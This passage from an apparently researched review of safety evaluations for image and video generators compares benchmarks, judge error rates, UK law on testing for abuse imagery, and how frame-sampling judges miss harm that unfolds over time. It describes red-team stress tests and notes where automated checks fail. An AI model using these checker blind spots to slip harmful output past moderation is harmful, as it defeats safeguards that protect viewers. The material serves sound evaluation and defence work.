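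If the true rate were 50%, the same judge would report 46%, which is close enough for most purposes. A judge that researchers have checked only on a set full of harmful pictures may therefore be unsuitable for ordinary requests.

Counting a prompt as harmful when at least one of its outputs is flagged increases the effect of the judge's false positives. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs and its mistakes are independent, a completely harmless model would appear to produce harm for about 4% of prompts with two outputs per prompt, and for almost 10% with five.

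In principle, a tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the earlier formula for the measured rate to find the true one:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In this example the TPR (the sensitivity) is 90% and the FPR is 2%. The formula correctly returns 0.5%, but a small error in the FPR changes the result a lot. If the tester took the FPR to be 1.5%, the estimate would be about 1.1%, and at 2.5% it would fall below zero. Checking the judge on 1,000 harmless pictures would still leave the FPR uncertain by almost a percentage point either way.

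A better solution is for people to review every flagged picture. In the example, they would review 244 pictures instead of 10,000 and find the 45 harmful ones among them, giving a rate of 0.45%. This slightly underestimates the true rate because the judge passed five harmful pictures. Checking a random sample of the passed pictures would show whether the judge was missing many more.

Friedrich and colleagues faced this problem with their 1,000 safe prompts, on which their models' unsafe rates ranged from 0.5% to 1.5%. They attributed these rates to classifier noise, which is plausible because a classifier with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 1% of safe images. But a small amount of real harm could produce the same rates. For the model trained on filtered images, a person could settle the question by checking the 12 flagged images.

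### What testers may not generate

Most of these studies leave out child sexual abuse material, although it is among the most serious harms an image generator can cause. The main reason is that making or possessing such images is a crime in many countries, so a researcher may commit an offence if a model produces one during a test. Friedrich and colleagues state that they could not legally train or test a model on this material, or on sexual images of people who had not consented.

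Partial exceptions include Potter and colleagues' list of 13 risks for video models, which contains the category, and the tests that Cinder ran for Black Forest Labs, although the published figures from those tests are only relative. Otherwise, much of the public evidence consists of images that have already circulated. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material, recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse images in 2025, up from 199 in 2024, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Those figures don't measure how readily any particular model produces such images.

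Scores for legal content are a poor substitute for testing whether a model produces illegal images. A developer may have worked to prevent illegal images while leaving violence or adult nudity alone. Such a model could do badly on a general benchmark but well on illegal images, which nobody outside the company can test. The opposite is also possible. Friedrich and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of whether any model produces illegal content.

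Britain has been working on a legal route for such tests. *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (PublicTechnology, 2025) reported that, in November 2025, developers could be criminally liable for creating or possessing the material even when testing a model's safety. The UK government proposed widening an existing power in the Crime and Policing Bill to authorise testing, so that regulations could give authorised testers a defence against the relevant offences. Ministers could then authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, according to the Home Office minister Lord Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025).

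The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Act also creates a separate offence for AI models optimised to make child abuse images, according to the UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August, the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked its section on these models as "Prospective", meaning not yet in force.

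Even once the power to permit testing is in force, the government's design requires ministers to make regulations and then authorise particular testers before anyone is protected. Unless the regulations are in place and they have been authorised, developers and researchers should assume that generating such an image is still a crime, whatever the purpose.

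## Image generators run without filters

Without filters, open-weight image generators produce harmful images for most prompts that clearly describe them. Zhang and colleagues tested eight of these generators on T2I-RiskyPrompt, a set of prompts that spell out the intended harm. Each model made two images per prompt, and a prompt counted as successful if at least one image showed the harm. Averaged over 14 categories, the success rate ranged from 0.774 for PixArt, a diffusion model, to 0.923 for Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3).

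The table shows four of the categories. It lists the models from least to most capable, following a ranking from the developers of HiDream.

| Model | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Drug crime | Logos | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 0.976 | 0.676 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.790 |
| PixArt | 0.208 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.529 | 0.774 |
| SDXL | 0.707 | 0.823 | 0.807 | 0.822 | 0.820 |
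| FLUX.1-dev | 0.955 | 0.863 | 0.911 | 0.965 | 0.889 |
| CogView4 | 0.760 | 0.878 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.881 |
| SD3 | 0.834 | 0.927 | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.923 |
| Janus Pro | 0.974 | 0.874 | 0.968 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| HiDream | 0.781 | 0.946 | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.903 |

Models with similar averages can differ widely between categories. SD 1.4, the oldest of the eight, and PixArt have almost the same average, but SD 1.4 produced explicit pornography for 97.6% of the prompts that asked for it, while PixArt did so for 20.8%. PixArt scored far higher than SD 1.4 for bloody scenes.

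Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models carry greater risk because they follow instructions better. An image may need small details to show drug use, the right relation between people and objects to show a theft, and legible lettering to show a logo. SD 1.4 scored well below SD3 on all three.

The team ran the models at different settings. Janus Pro made images 384 pixels wide, HiDream made them 1,024 pixels wide, and the other six made them 512 pixels wide. The diffusion models took between 20 and 50 steps. Some of the scores could therefore change at other settings.

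### Why Stable Diffusion 3 scores both high and low

Leng and colleagues reached a very different result for the same family of models. They tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, its faster Turbo version and five multimodal language models, with all external safeguards switched off. Their 1,184 prompts included 500 posts from the forum 4chan and 624 prompts from users of image generators. They made another 30 by inserting unsafe phrases into a template, then wrote a longer, more detailed version of each.

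Seven models each generated ten pictures per prompt, for a total of 82,880. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated classifier, labeled them all. Its labels had matched those of human reviewers on 89.2% of a sample of 400.

The two Stable Diffusion models had the lowest unsafe rates overall. On the long prompts, 28.0% of SD3.5 Large's pictures and 20.0% of Turbo's were unsafe. The rates for the multimodal language models ranged from 30.0% for TokenFlow to 61.3% for Janus Pro. Each percentage is based on 300 pictures from only 30 prompts, so the difference between SD3.5 Large and TokenFlow is about six pictures.

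The Stable Diffusion 3 family ranked first of eight in one study and near the bottom of seven in the other. The next table shows how its score falls as the test changes.

| Model | Prompts | What counts | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | T2I-RiskyPrompt, all categories | At least one of two pictures | Vision-language model told what to look for | 0.923 |
| SD3 | T2I-RiskyPrompt, without copyright and politics | One picture | Two classifiers | 0.785 |
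| SD3 | I2P | One picture | Two classifiers | 0.321 |
| SD3.5 Large | 30 long prompts | Mean of ten pictures | Moderation API | 0.280 |
| SD3.5 Large | 220 prompts from I2P | Mean of ten pictures | A different classifier | 0.107 |

The largest drop, from 0.785 to 0.321, comes from changing only the prompts and keeping the same model, seed, classifiers and number of pictures. Part of the drop comes from the clearer wording of T2I-RiskyPrompt, and part from the selection of prompts that had already worked on SD3 or FLUX. Separating the two effects would require results for the rejected prompts.

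The first two rows differ in counting rule, judge and categories. The counting rule alone could have a large effect on the result. If 92.3% of prompts give at least one harmful picture out of two generated, the share of all pictures that are harmful could be anywhere from 46% to 92%.

The effect of the model version is unknown, because neither study ran both SD3 and SD3.5 on the same prompts with the same judge. Zhang and colleagues also don't state the size of their SD3 model.

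The choice of comparison models matters too. Seven of the eight models in the first study were diffusion models, whereas five of the seven in the second were multimodal language models. Janus Pro was in both studies, so it can serve as a common reference. When Zhang and colleagues generated one image per prompt and scored it with the two classifiers, Janus Pro scored higher than SD3 on all six prompt sets, including I2P (0.574 to 0.321) and T2I-RiskyPrompt (0.853 to 0.785). This agrees with Leng and colleagues.

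SD3's lead over Janus Pro in the main results depends heavily on one category, pictures of illegal trade, where SD3 scored 0.916 and Janus Pro 0.549. Across the other nine categories of sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content, Janus Pro averaged 0.928 and SD3 0.913. The two studies therefore disagree much less than their headline rankings suggest.

Leng and colleagues conclude more broadly that multimodal language models are more prone to generating unsafe images than diffusion models, but their own supplementary results make this doubtful as a general rule. They rescored the pictures with a second classifier, which had matched human judgments on 73.5% of the sample. On the long prompts, it flagged 38.3% of pictures from SD3.5 Large and 35.0% from FLUX.1-schnell, both diffusion models, compared with 31.3% from Janus, the predecessor of Janus Pro. On the short template prompts, it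 flagged 49.0% of FLUX.1-schnell's pictures, compared with 39.0% for Janus and 39.7% for TokenFlow.

Janus Pro, Bagel and VILA-U still scored higher than both versions of SD3.5 on the long prompts with both of the judges that rated them. This is good evidence of a difference between these particular models, but only weak evidence that the type of model explains it, since the models also differ in training data, size and developer.

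### Inability and restraint

A low score can mean that a model can't draw the requested scene, or that its developers trained it not to. SD3.5 scores low partly because it can't draw what the prompts describe. Its damaged images contain black patches, meaningless shapes or illegible lettering, and some just display fragments of the prompt as text. Leng and colleagues tested all seven models with 50 forum prompts and harmless versions of them.

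| Model | Damaged, harmless prompts | Damaged, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Bagel | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Janus | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| TokenFlow | 4.5% | 0% |
| Janus Pro | 0% | 0% |
| VILA-U | 0% | 0% |

Turbo returned slightly more damaged images for the harmless prompts than for the unsafe ones, which again points to inability rather than safety training. The difference of 4.5 points for SD3.5 Large is small enough to be chance. (All the percentages are multiples of half a point, which isn't possible with the 500 pictures made for each cell, so the annotators probably labelled only some of them.)

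Because the Moderation API passed almost all the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe, the damage lowers the measured rate. If a judge passes every damaged image, the unsafe share of the readable ones is

$$\text{unsafe share of readable images} = \frac{\text{unsafe share of all images}}{1-\text{damaged share}}$$

On all 500 forum prompts, the second classifier flagged 1.2% of SD3.5 Large's images, 7.6% of Turbo's, 14.1% of Janus Pro's and 38.7% of VILA-U's. Janus Pro had no damaged images in the 50-prompt sample. If the damage rates in that sample held for all 500 prompts, about 6% of SD3.5 Large's undamaged images and about 22% of Turbo's would be unsafe.

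The correction would therefore move Turbo from below Janus Pro to above it, but leave SD3.5 Large well below both multimodal models. The correction is rough. Leng and colleagues chose the 50 prompts for their complicated language, so the damage rate across all 500 is probably lower, and they didn't report how the second classifier treats damaged images. A readable image can also fail to show what the prompt asked for. Damage explains some of the gap between these models, but probably not all of it.

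Language produces the same effect in a more extreme form. Both SD3.5 models scored zero on the Chinese versions of the long prompts, and the multimodal models also understood Chinese less well than English. VILA-U scored 0.243 on the Chinese prompts with no filter, and 0.460 on the English ones even after a filter had removed some of its unsafe pictures, so a test in one language can't establish how a model behaves in another.

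Leng and colleagues also tested whether the multimodal models scored higher because they elaborate on a harmful prompt before drawing it, adding harm that the user hadn't asked for. They asked Bagel, Janus and Janus Pro to rewrite the long prompts, and all three made them less offensive. Average toxicity fell from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247. This is evidence against the explanation, although a model may not process a prompt the same way when it draws a picture as when it rewrites text on request.

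Damage doesn't always make a model look safer. Friedrich and colleagues repeatedly scored one model as it trained only on images that a classifier had passed as safe. Early on, the model produced pure noise, which the judge never flagged. The judge flagged 33.5% of its pictures after 25,000 training steps and 15.6% by 100,000 steps, when the pictures had improved. The half-trained model may have drawn distorted bodies that looked injured. A tester should count damaged and badly distorted pictures separately because they may raise or lower the score.

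PixArt scored low on explicit pornography, but its scores of 0.912 on bloody content and 0.946 on terrifying content show that it can follow a harmful prompt. Zhang and colleagues looked at its pictures and found them much less explicit than the pornographic prompts. They infer that PixArt's developers probably built a safeguard against pornography into the model's weights.

That is plausible, but the pictures alone can't confirm it. A model whose training images included very little nudity would also fail to draw it, even without safety training. The developers might have removed nude images on purpose, or used a collection that happened to contain few. PixArt's other low score, 0.529 for logos, probably has nothing to do with safety, since logos need accurate lettering.

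A tester could help narrow this down with harmless requests that need the same knowledge, such as asking PixArt for a marble nude or an anatomical drawing from a medical textbook. If it drew those well but avoided nudity in sexual scenes, it would have the knowledge, and something in its training would be suppressing its use in those scenes. If it failed at all of them, missing knowledge would be the simpler explanation, though the developers could have caused the failure deliberately by filtering the data or erasing the concept of nudity.

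Restraint can also be partial. Zhang and colleagues report that SD3 sometimes produced a merely suggestive picture from an explicit prompt, which they attribute to safety training. They labeled such prompts both explicit and borderline. A yes-or-no score may count a suggestive picture as a success, just like a pornographic one, so SD3's score of 0.834 for explicit pornography may overstate how explicit its pictures were.

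A model also fills in details that a harmful prompt leaves open. Leng and colleagues gave all five multimodal models ten sexual prompts that didn't specify anyone's sex, and made ten pictures per prompt with each model. Bagel drew women in 80% of its pictures, while Janus Pro drew men in 82%. They reported no percentages for TokenFlow because they say it can't produce explicit images, but they don't establish whether it refuses or lacks the ability.

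### Newer models and higher scores

Friedrich and colleagues compared 12 open-weight models spanning more than four years. The share of unsafe pictures rose from one generation to the next, and rose faster for some kinds of harm than for others.

Twelve models are a small sample, and some may not be independent evidence, because models from the same developer often share data and methods. Felix Friedrich, the lead author, works at Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX and so has an interest in how people explain the rise. The team sent each developer the results for its models before publication.

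The measured rate could have risen because newer models follow prompts better and draw more realistic pictures, so the rise doesn't show that developers have become less careful. Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation for clearly worded requests. When their eight models made one picture for each prompt in T2I-RiskyPrompt, the rank correlation between capability and risk was 0.79, on a scale from −1 (reversed orderings) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical orderings).

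The same calculation for the five older prompt sets gives correlations between −0.33 and 0.26, none of which is distinguishable from zero with eight models. On I2P, for example, SD 1.4 produced risky pictures for 33.6% of prompts and HiDream, the most capable of the eight, for 22.4%. The claim that more capable models are more dangerous therefore holds on only one of the six prompt sets, and that set contains only prompts that two of the more capable models had already drawn successfully. Capability seems to matter most when the prompt clearly describes the harm, which is also when following the prompt well helps most.

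Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues trained two versions of the same model on the same filtered images, one with three times as many parameters as the other. Of the larger version's pictures, 16.3% were unsafe, compared with 16.6% of the smaller version's. Realism is a more likely contributor, since further training on attractive, harmless pictures raised the unsafe rate of every model they tried it on.

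Weaker curation, meaning less careful removal of harmful images from the training data, could also have raised the rates. In Friedrich and colleagues' controlled experiment, a higher proportion of unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs. Researchers can't tell whether weaker curation raised these rates without knowing what developers removed from each model's training data, and many developers don't publish this.

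The comparison across releases offers some indirect evidence, because nudity stayed fairly stable while self-harm increased sharply. If developers had stopped filtering altogether, or if capability were the only influence, nudity should have risen too. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that most large developers filter sexual images out of their training data but do much less about other harms. Greater capability combined with filtering aimed mainly at nudity would fit this pattern better than either explanation alone.

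Zhang and colleagues' results look similar in places. From SD 1.4 to HiDream, the score for explicit pornography fell from 0.976 to 0.781, while the score for drug crime rose from 0.741 to 0.994. The pornography score had almost no room to rise, though, and it stayed above 0.95 for both FLUX.1-dev and Janus Pro. If developers are filtering out sexual content, some are doing it better than others.

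Running old and new models on matched harmful and harmless prompts would separate these explanations better. Suppose a new model draws 90% of the harmless scenes correctly and an old one 60%. If the new model also draws harmful scenes correctly 1.5 times as often, better prompt-following is enough to explain the gap. If the ratio for harmful scenes is much higher, something else has changed, such as the training data or the safety training. Leng and colleagues' damage test used matched prompts, but only on models from a single generation.

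Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse to generate. A company may focus on blocking illegal content, such as sexual images of children or of real people without their consent, and allow violence and adult nudity. Its newer model could become much safer by the company's own standard and still score worse on a broad test that also counts weapons and disasters. For example, Black Forest Labs' results for FLUX.2, a newer open-weight model, cover sexual images of real people and of children. They are reported as relative reductions, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of unsafe output from the 12 models.

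## Video generators run without filters

In *VMDT*, open-weight video generators running without filters produced harmful videos for between a third and almost half of direct harmful requests. Potter and colleagues tested four such models and three commercial services on 780 prompts covering 13 kinds of risk. Half the prompts were direct requests, and the other half were GPT-4o's rewordings of them. GPT-4o also judged the videos. The table shows the share of requests that passed each system's safeguards and the share that produced a harmful video.

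| System | Direct, passed | Direct, harmful | Reworded, passed | Reworded, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 (open) | 100% | 34% | 100% | 14% |
| CogVideoX-5B (open) | 100% | 45% | 100% | 26% |
| OpenSora 1.2 (open) | 100% | 46% | 100% | 21% |
| Vchitect-2.0 (open) | 100% | 46% | 100% | 19% |
| Pika (service) | 95% | 52% | 100% | 28% |
| Luma (service) | 58% | 19% | 92% | 14% |
| Nova Reel (service) | 19% | 8% | 54% | 11% |

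The open models have no filters, so their harmful shares show how often the models themselves generate harmful video from these prompts. With about 390 prompts of each kind, the one-point differences between CogVideoX-5B, OpenSora 1.2 and Vchitect-2.0 on direct requests are meaningless, but VideoCrafter2's lower score is probably a real difference. Image generators' much higher scores on T2I-RiskyPrompt are not evidence that video models are safer, because that set contains only prompts that had already worked on an image model, and each prompt had two tries.

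Among the services, Pika blocked only 5% of direct requests. Without filters, it would have produced harmful videos for 52% to 57% of direct requests, depending on what the blocked ones would have produced. That rate is at least as high as any open model's. The same calculation gives 19% to 61% for Luma and 8% to 89% for Nova Reel, so their low scores don't show that their generators are less likely to produce harmful videos. About 42% of the videos Nova Reel delivered for direct requests were harmful, which is close to the open models' rates.

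Results also varied by type of risk. Luma and Nova Reel blocked many requests for sexual content and child abuse material, but let through most requests involving physical harm (such as flashing that can trigger epileptic seizures) or harm that emerges only over time. Potter and colleagues found all seven systems unsafe on physical harm and intellectual property, which includes logos and flags.

Scores for single categories are less reliable than the averages. Two researchers reviewed 435 of GPT-4o's decisions and agreed with about 96% of those on nudity, but only 72% of those on violence and 73% of those on drugs and other substances. They saw GPT-4o's decision before judging each video, which may have made them more likely to agree.

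### Why rewording reduced the harm

Rewording the prompts reduced the open models' shares of harmful videos by between 42% and 59%. These models ran without filters, so either the videos must have shown less harm or the judge must have recognised less of it.

Potter and colleagues favour the explanation that *MMDT* gave for image models, which is that the models fail to render what the prompts describe. Their rewording places the harmful act in a more complicated scene, and a video model has to keep the people and objects consistent while the action unfolds. If it loses track of who is doing what, a prompt for an assault in a crowded market may produce a video of people shopping. In the same benchmark's separate accuracy test, the four open models averaged only 36% to 49% at showing the objects, actions and other details specified in the prompts.

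Weak ability may not be the whole explanation, though. Luma and Pika averaged 68% and 63% in the accuracy test, so they should have coped better with complicated scenes. Yet the harmful share of Pika's delivered videos fell from about 55% to 28%, and Luma's fell from about 33% to 15%. (Luma's filters also let through a different mix of requests each time, so Pika is the cleaner comparison.)

The reworded prompts may have asked for less visible harm. GPT-4o, the judge, may also have been more lenient because it saw each prompt along with the frames. It was told to judge only the frames, but a harmless-sounding prompt could still have influenced it.

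Matched harmless prompts, like those Leng and colleagues used for image models, would test the first explanation. Judging the same videos again without the prompts would show whether the prompts' wording had affected the judge.

### An earlier test with one unfiltered model

In 2024, Miao and colleagues used T2VSafetyBench to compare video generators with different filters. Open-Sora 1.1 had no filter, Pika had a prompt filter, Gen2 had an output filter and Stable Video Diffusion had both. For some of the benchmark's 12 categories, the table gives the share of videos that human reviewers considered unsafe.

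| Category | Open-Sora 1.1 | Pika | Gen2 | Stable Video Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 49.8% | 30.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Borderline pornography | 24.1% | 51.3% | 31.1% | 5.7% |
| Violence | 95.2% | 65.6% | 55.2% | 56.2% |
| Gore | 61.8% | 91.1% | 4.0% | 24.3% |
| Harm over time | 3.2% | 90.6% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 52.1% | 59.0% | 40.9% | 46.8% |

Open-Sora, the unfiltered model, was not the worst on average. It produced pornography for about half of the prompts that asked for it, but often missed the hints in borderline prompts and returned harmless videos. It also struggled with automatically generated attack prompts, some of which contained gibberish.

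Filters don't explain all of the lower scores either. Pika accepted requests for brand logos but returned videos without them, which Miao and colleagues attribute to its training. They suggest the same explanation for the lack of blood in Gen2's videos. Since the systems differed in both their generators and their filters, the test can't show how much each contributed.

In *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran prompts from 4chan and Lexica through the open model MagicTime. They generated 5,607 videos, kept 2,112 after discarding duplicates and poorly made ones, and confirmed 937 as unsafe with the help of 403 recruits. Because they discarded so many videos, 937 out of 5,607 does not measure how often the model produces unsafe ones. The most common label for the unsafe videos was "distorted/weird", applied to 590 of them, so some may have disturbed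 viewers because the model rendered people badly.

*VMDT* improved on these tests by including four unfiltered models and by reporting separately how often requests passed the safeguards and how often they produced harm. *The Price of Consistency* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 66% to 74% for an attack on five open video models, compared with 57% to 68% for unaltered T2VSafetyBench prompts. The paper describes no filters on those models, so both ranges reflect what the models generate rather than filter evasion.

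### Harm that appears only over time

Three of the four systems in the 2024 test almost never produced harmful content that emerged only over the course of a video. Pika did so more often, which Miao and colleagues attribute to its greater ability to generate continuous action. Open models have since become able to generate continuous action too.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, tested the open model LTX-Video on 52 harmful actions from T2VSafetyBench that break down into innocent-looking stages. They ran each prompt unaltered with four seeds, producing 208 videos. A vision-language model assessed eight frames from each video in order, while a separate checker, Q16, assessed the same frames one at a time. In 12.5% of the videos, the vision-language model flagged harm but Q16 flagged none of the frames.

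This figure excludes any harmful videos the checker blocked, so by this judge's standard LTX-Video's generation tendency for these prompts is at least 12.5%. Four other open models (AnimateDiff, Wan2.1 and two versions of CogVideoX) scored between 29% and 46% with one seed per prompt, but on a smaller set.

LTX-Video scored zero on another 71 prompts, where the harm depended on viewers connecting separate elements of the video. So some kinds of harm that develop over the course of a video are still difficult for at least one open model to generate.

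The results depend heavily on the seed and on how strict the checker is. For 32.7% of the 52 actions, at least one of the four videos counted as a success. Cao and colleagues set the checker's threshold using only 30 harmless videos. When they recalculated it from random resamples of those videos, that share ranged from 27% to 62%.

To test whether the harm lay in the order of the frames, the team recruited 110 people to rate 61 videos that the judge had labeled harmful and the checker had passed, along with 64 harmless ones. Each person saw only one form of the videos. A rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block.

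| What people saw | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The video | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| The eight frames the judge had seen | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| The video with its frames shuffled | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| The video in reverse | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Shuffling the frames also makes the motion jerky, which could have made the action harder to recognise. But reversing a video keeps the motion smooth, and people blocked even fewer of the reversed videos. This is good evidence that much of the harm came from the order of the frames. The low rate for single frames is less surprising, because the team had chosen videos whose sampled frames had passed a checker.

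A judge that scores frames separately typically keeps the highest score. If $s(f_t)$ is the harm score of frame $t$ in a video of $T$ frames, the video's score is

$$b = \max_{1 \le t \le T} s(f_t)$$

Shuffling the frames leaves the maximum frame score unchanged, so the harmful video and its shuffled version receive the same score. A program that processes whole videos may also ignore frame order. Cao and colleagues shuffled the frames of 168 real action videos and used X-CLIP, which compares videos with text, to score how well each version matched its description. The average score moved from 0.2429 to 0.2430. Testers can check a judge the same way, by seeing whether its verdicts change when the frames are shuffled.

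### How many frames the judge sees

Most automated judges see only a sample of the frames, so they can miss a brief harmful moment. If the sampled frames are evenly spaced and the moment is equally likely to occur at any point, the chance that at least one sampled frame falls within it is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{L}{\Delta}\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the moment and $\Delta$ is the time between sampled frames. Miao and colleagues sampled one frame per second, so a judge would have about a 50% chance of seeing an injury that was visible for half a second. They considered this rate sufficient because the videos they tested changed only gradually. That may not hold for newer models with faster action.

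Potter and colleagues used ten frames from each video regardless of its length, so a judge gets a frame about every half-second for a five-second video but about every second for a ten-second one. In T2VSafetyBench, Open-Sora's videos lasted 16 seconds and Pika's lasted three, so GPT-4 received about five times as many frames from each Open-Sora video. Some of the difference between the two generators' scores may reflect video length.

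Cao and colleagues measured the effect of checking only eight frames per video by running the checker on all 97. Across all prompt wordings, 107 videos had counted as successes under the eight-frame check. The full check found an unsafe frame in 35 of them. The other 72 passed on every frame, although the judge still rated the sequence as harmful.

Checking more frames also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of harmless frames and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 8% of harmless videos when checking eight frames per video and 62% when checking 97. The real increase would be smaller because neighbouring frames look alike, but a threshold that suits eight frames may still be too strict for 97.

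Sampling frames works especially poorly for detecting flashing lights. If a light flashes four times a second and the judge gets a frame every half-second, the light could be at the same point in its cycle in every sampled frame and so look steady. This may be one reason the researchers agreed with only 77% of GPT-4o's decisions on physical harm. A program that measures changes in brightness across all the frames would detect flashing better.

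People who watch the whole video avoid these problems. For *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video with sound, three experts reviewed every output and the majority decided whether it was safe.

### Starting from an image

Many video generators also accept a starting image, along with text describing how to animate it. A harmless image can lead to a harmless or harmful video depending on the text. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of hands beside a knife, which becomes a cooking video if the text says to chop vegetables and a video of an injury if it says to self-harm.

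Sometimes the image and the text are each harmless on their own. A picture of two rival politicians and an instruction to make them hug could produce a convincing video of an event that never happened. A filter would have to consider the image and text together to recognise the risk before generation.

Ma and colleagues paired 392 starting images with text intended to produce harmful videos, then tested three open models and two commercial services. GPT-4o scored each video for unsafety from 0 to 100, and another model scored how well the video followed the text. The reported results are average scores, so an unsafety score of 44.5 does not mean that 44.5% of videos were harmful.

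| System | Unsafety, average | Following the text, average | Unsafety, violence | Following the text, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2VGen-XL (open) | 31.0 | 50.1 | 46.1 | 45.3 |
| CogVideoX (open) | 44.5 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 54.2 |
| Open-Sora-Plan (open) | 33.6 | 63.2 | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| Gen-3 Turbo (service) | 17.1 | 46.9 | 16.2 | 23.2 |
| Kling (service) | 24.7 | 59.8 | 15.0 | 30.7 |

CogVideoX followed the text best and was also the least safe, which Ma and colleagues see as a trade-off between safety and quality. But Open-Sora-Plan followed the text almost as well, and its unsafety score was 11 points lower. CogVideoX's higher unsafety score came largely from certain categories, such as self-harm, where it scored 70.8 and the other two open models scored about 37. On sexual content it scored lower than both, despite following the text better.

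The services' lower scores may come partly from their filters, which rejected some of the requests. Kling scored 91.3 for following text in the trademark category but only 30.7 for violence. Kling may be bad at depicting violence, but filtering would produce the same pattern if a rejected request counted as zero on both scales.

All the text in this benchmark steers the video towards harm, so the scores don't measure how often an open model would make a harmful video from the same image when the user asked for something innocent.

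## Harmful outputs from ordinary requests

Image generators rarely seem to produce harmful pictures when nobody asks for them. The 2023 study that introduced the Unsafe Diffusion prompts found a rate of about 0.5% for harmless prompts, using models that are now several generations old. Friedrich and colleagues found about 1% in 2026. These rates are so low that errors in judging the images could account for much or all of them, so the true rate is unknown. Ordinary requests are still the strictest test of a model's own tendency to produce harmful images, because the prompts contain nothing harmful.

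Friedrich and colleagues had seven models each draw one picture for the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The models differed only in their training images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Training images | Pictures flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 12 |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 9 |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 6 |
| 1.2% | 100,000 | 14 |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 10 |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 5 |
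| 9.6% | 1 million | 15 |

The number of flagged pictures doesn't increase with the share of unsafe images in the training data. The models with the fewest and the most flagged pictures both had training data in which 9.6% of the images were unsafe. If all seven models had the same true rate of flagged pictures, chance would produce a spread at least this wide about one time in five.

The paper concludes that ordinary users would not notice contamination in the training data, which goes a little beyond the evidence. The judge flagged 1.00% of pictures from the three most contaminated models and 1.03% from the other four, but with so few flagged pictures, the real difference could be almost half a percentage point in either direction.

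Another of the team's results supports their view that most of the 1% is classifier noise. For a separate experiment, they collected 1.5 million real photographs from the web, and the same classifier flagged 0.94% of them, about the same rate as for the generated pictures. Some of the flagged photographs may be unsafe by the classifier's standards, however. The team has released its generated pictures to researchers, so someone could check the 71 flagged ones by eye.

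### What half a percent would mean

A rate of 0.5% would mean 50,000 harmful pictures in every ten million. If every picture carried the same independent risk, a person who made 200 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful picture. But the risk is probably uneven, with most ordinary prompts never producing harmful pictures and a few producing them often.

A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pictures can't measure such a rate, because its false alarms alone would number about 50,000.

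Human reviewers can establish it, but they need a large sample. Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 pictures. Finding no harmful pictures in a small sample is weak reassurance. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent pictures is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A tester who reviews 1,000 pictures and finds nothing harmful can rule out rates of harmful output above about 0.3%, but a rate of 0.3% would still mean 30,000 harmful pictures in ten million. With an open-weight model, the tester should also check that the copy is the developer's original, since someone may have altered it to produce harmful pictures.

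### Prompts that only look harmless

When OpenAI tested DALL·E 2, it found some explicit material that appeared without an explicit or suggestive prompt, which it called "spurious content." An image of a real gun would count if the user had asked for a toy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had done little testing for this.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find more examples, which ran from July to October 2023. Participants typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and could submit any they thought harmful. Five professional raters judged each submission, and participants earned points for every rater who considered the prompt safe but the picture unsafe.

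The contest produced 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures from 88 people. The pairs don't measure how often harmless prompts lead to harmful pictures, because participants searched for failures and submitted only the ones they found. One participant tried more than 7,000 prompts and supplied over a third of the pairs.

The ratings do show how many of the submissions were what the organisers wanted. The team also ran automated safety classifiers on the prompts.

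| Prompt, according to raters | Prompt, according to classifiers | Pairs | Pictures that raters considered unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 657 | 64.1% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 132 | 37.1% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 504 | 86.7% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 227 | 73.1% |

"Unsafe" here means that fewer than three of the five raters chose "safe", so it includes doubtful cases. Even so, only about 470 pairs, or 31%, had a safe prompt and an unsafe picture.

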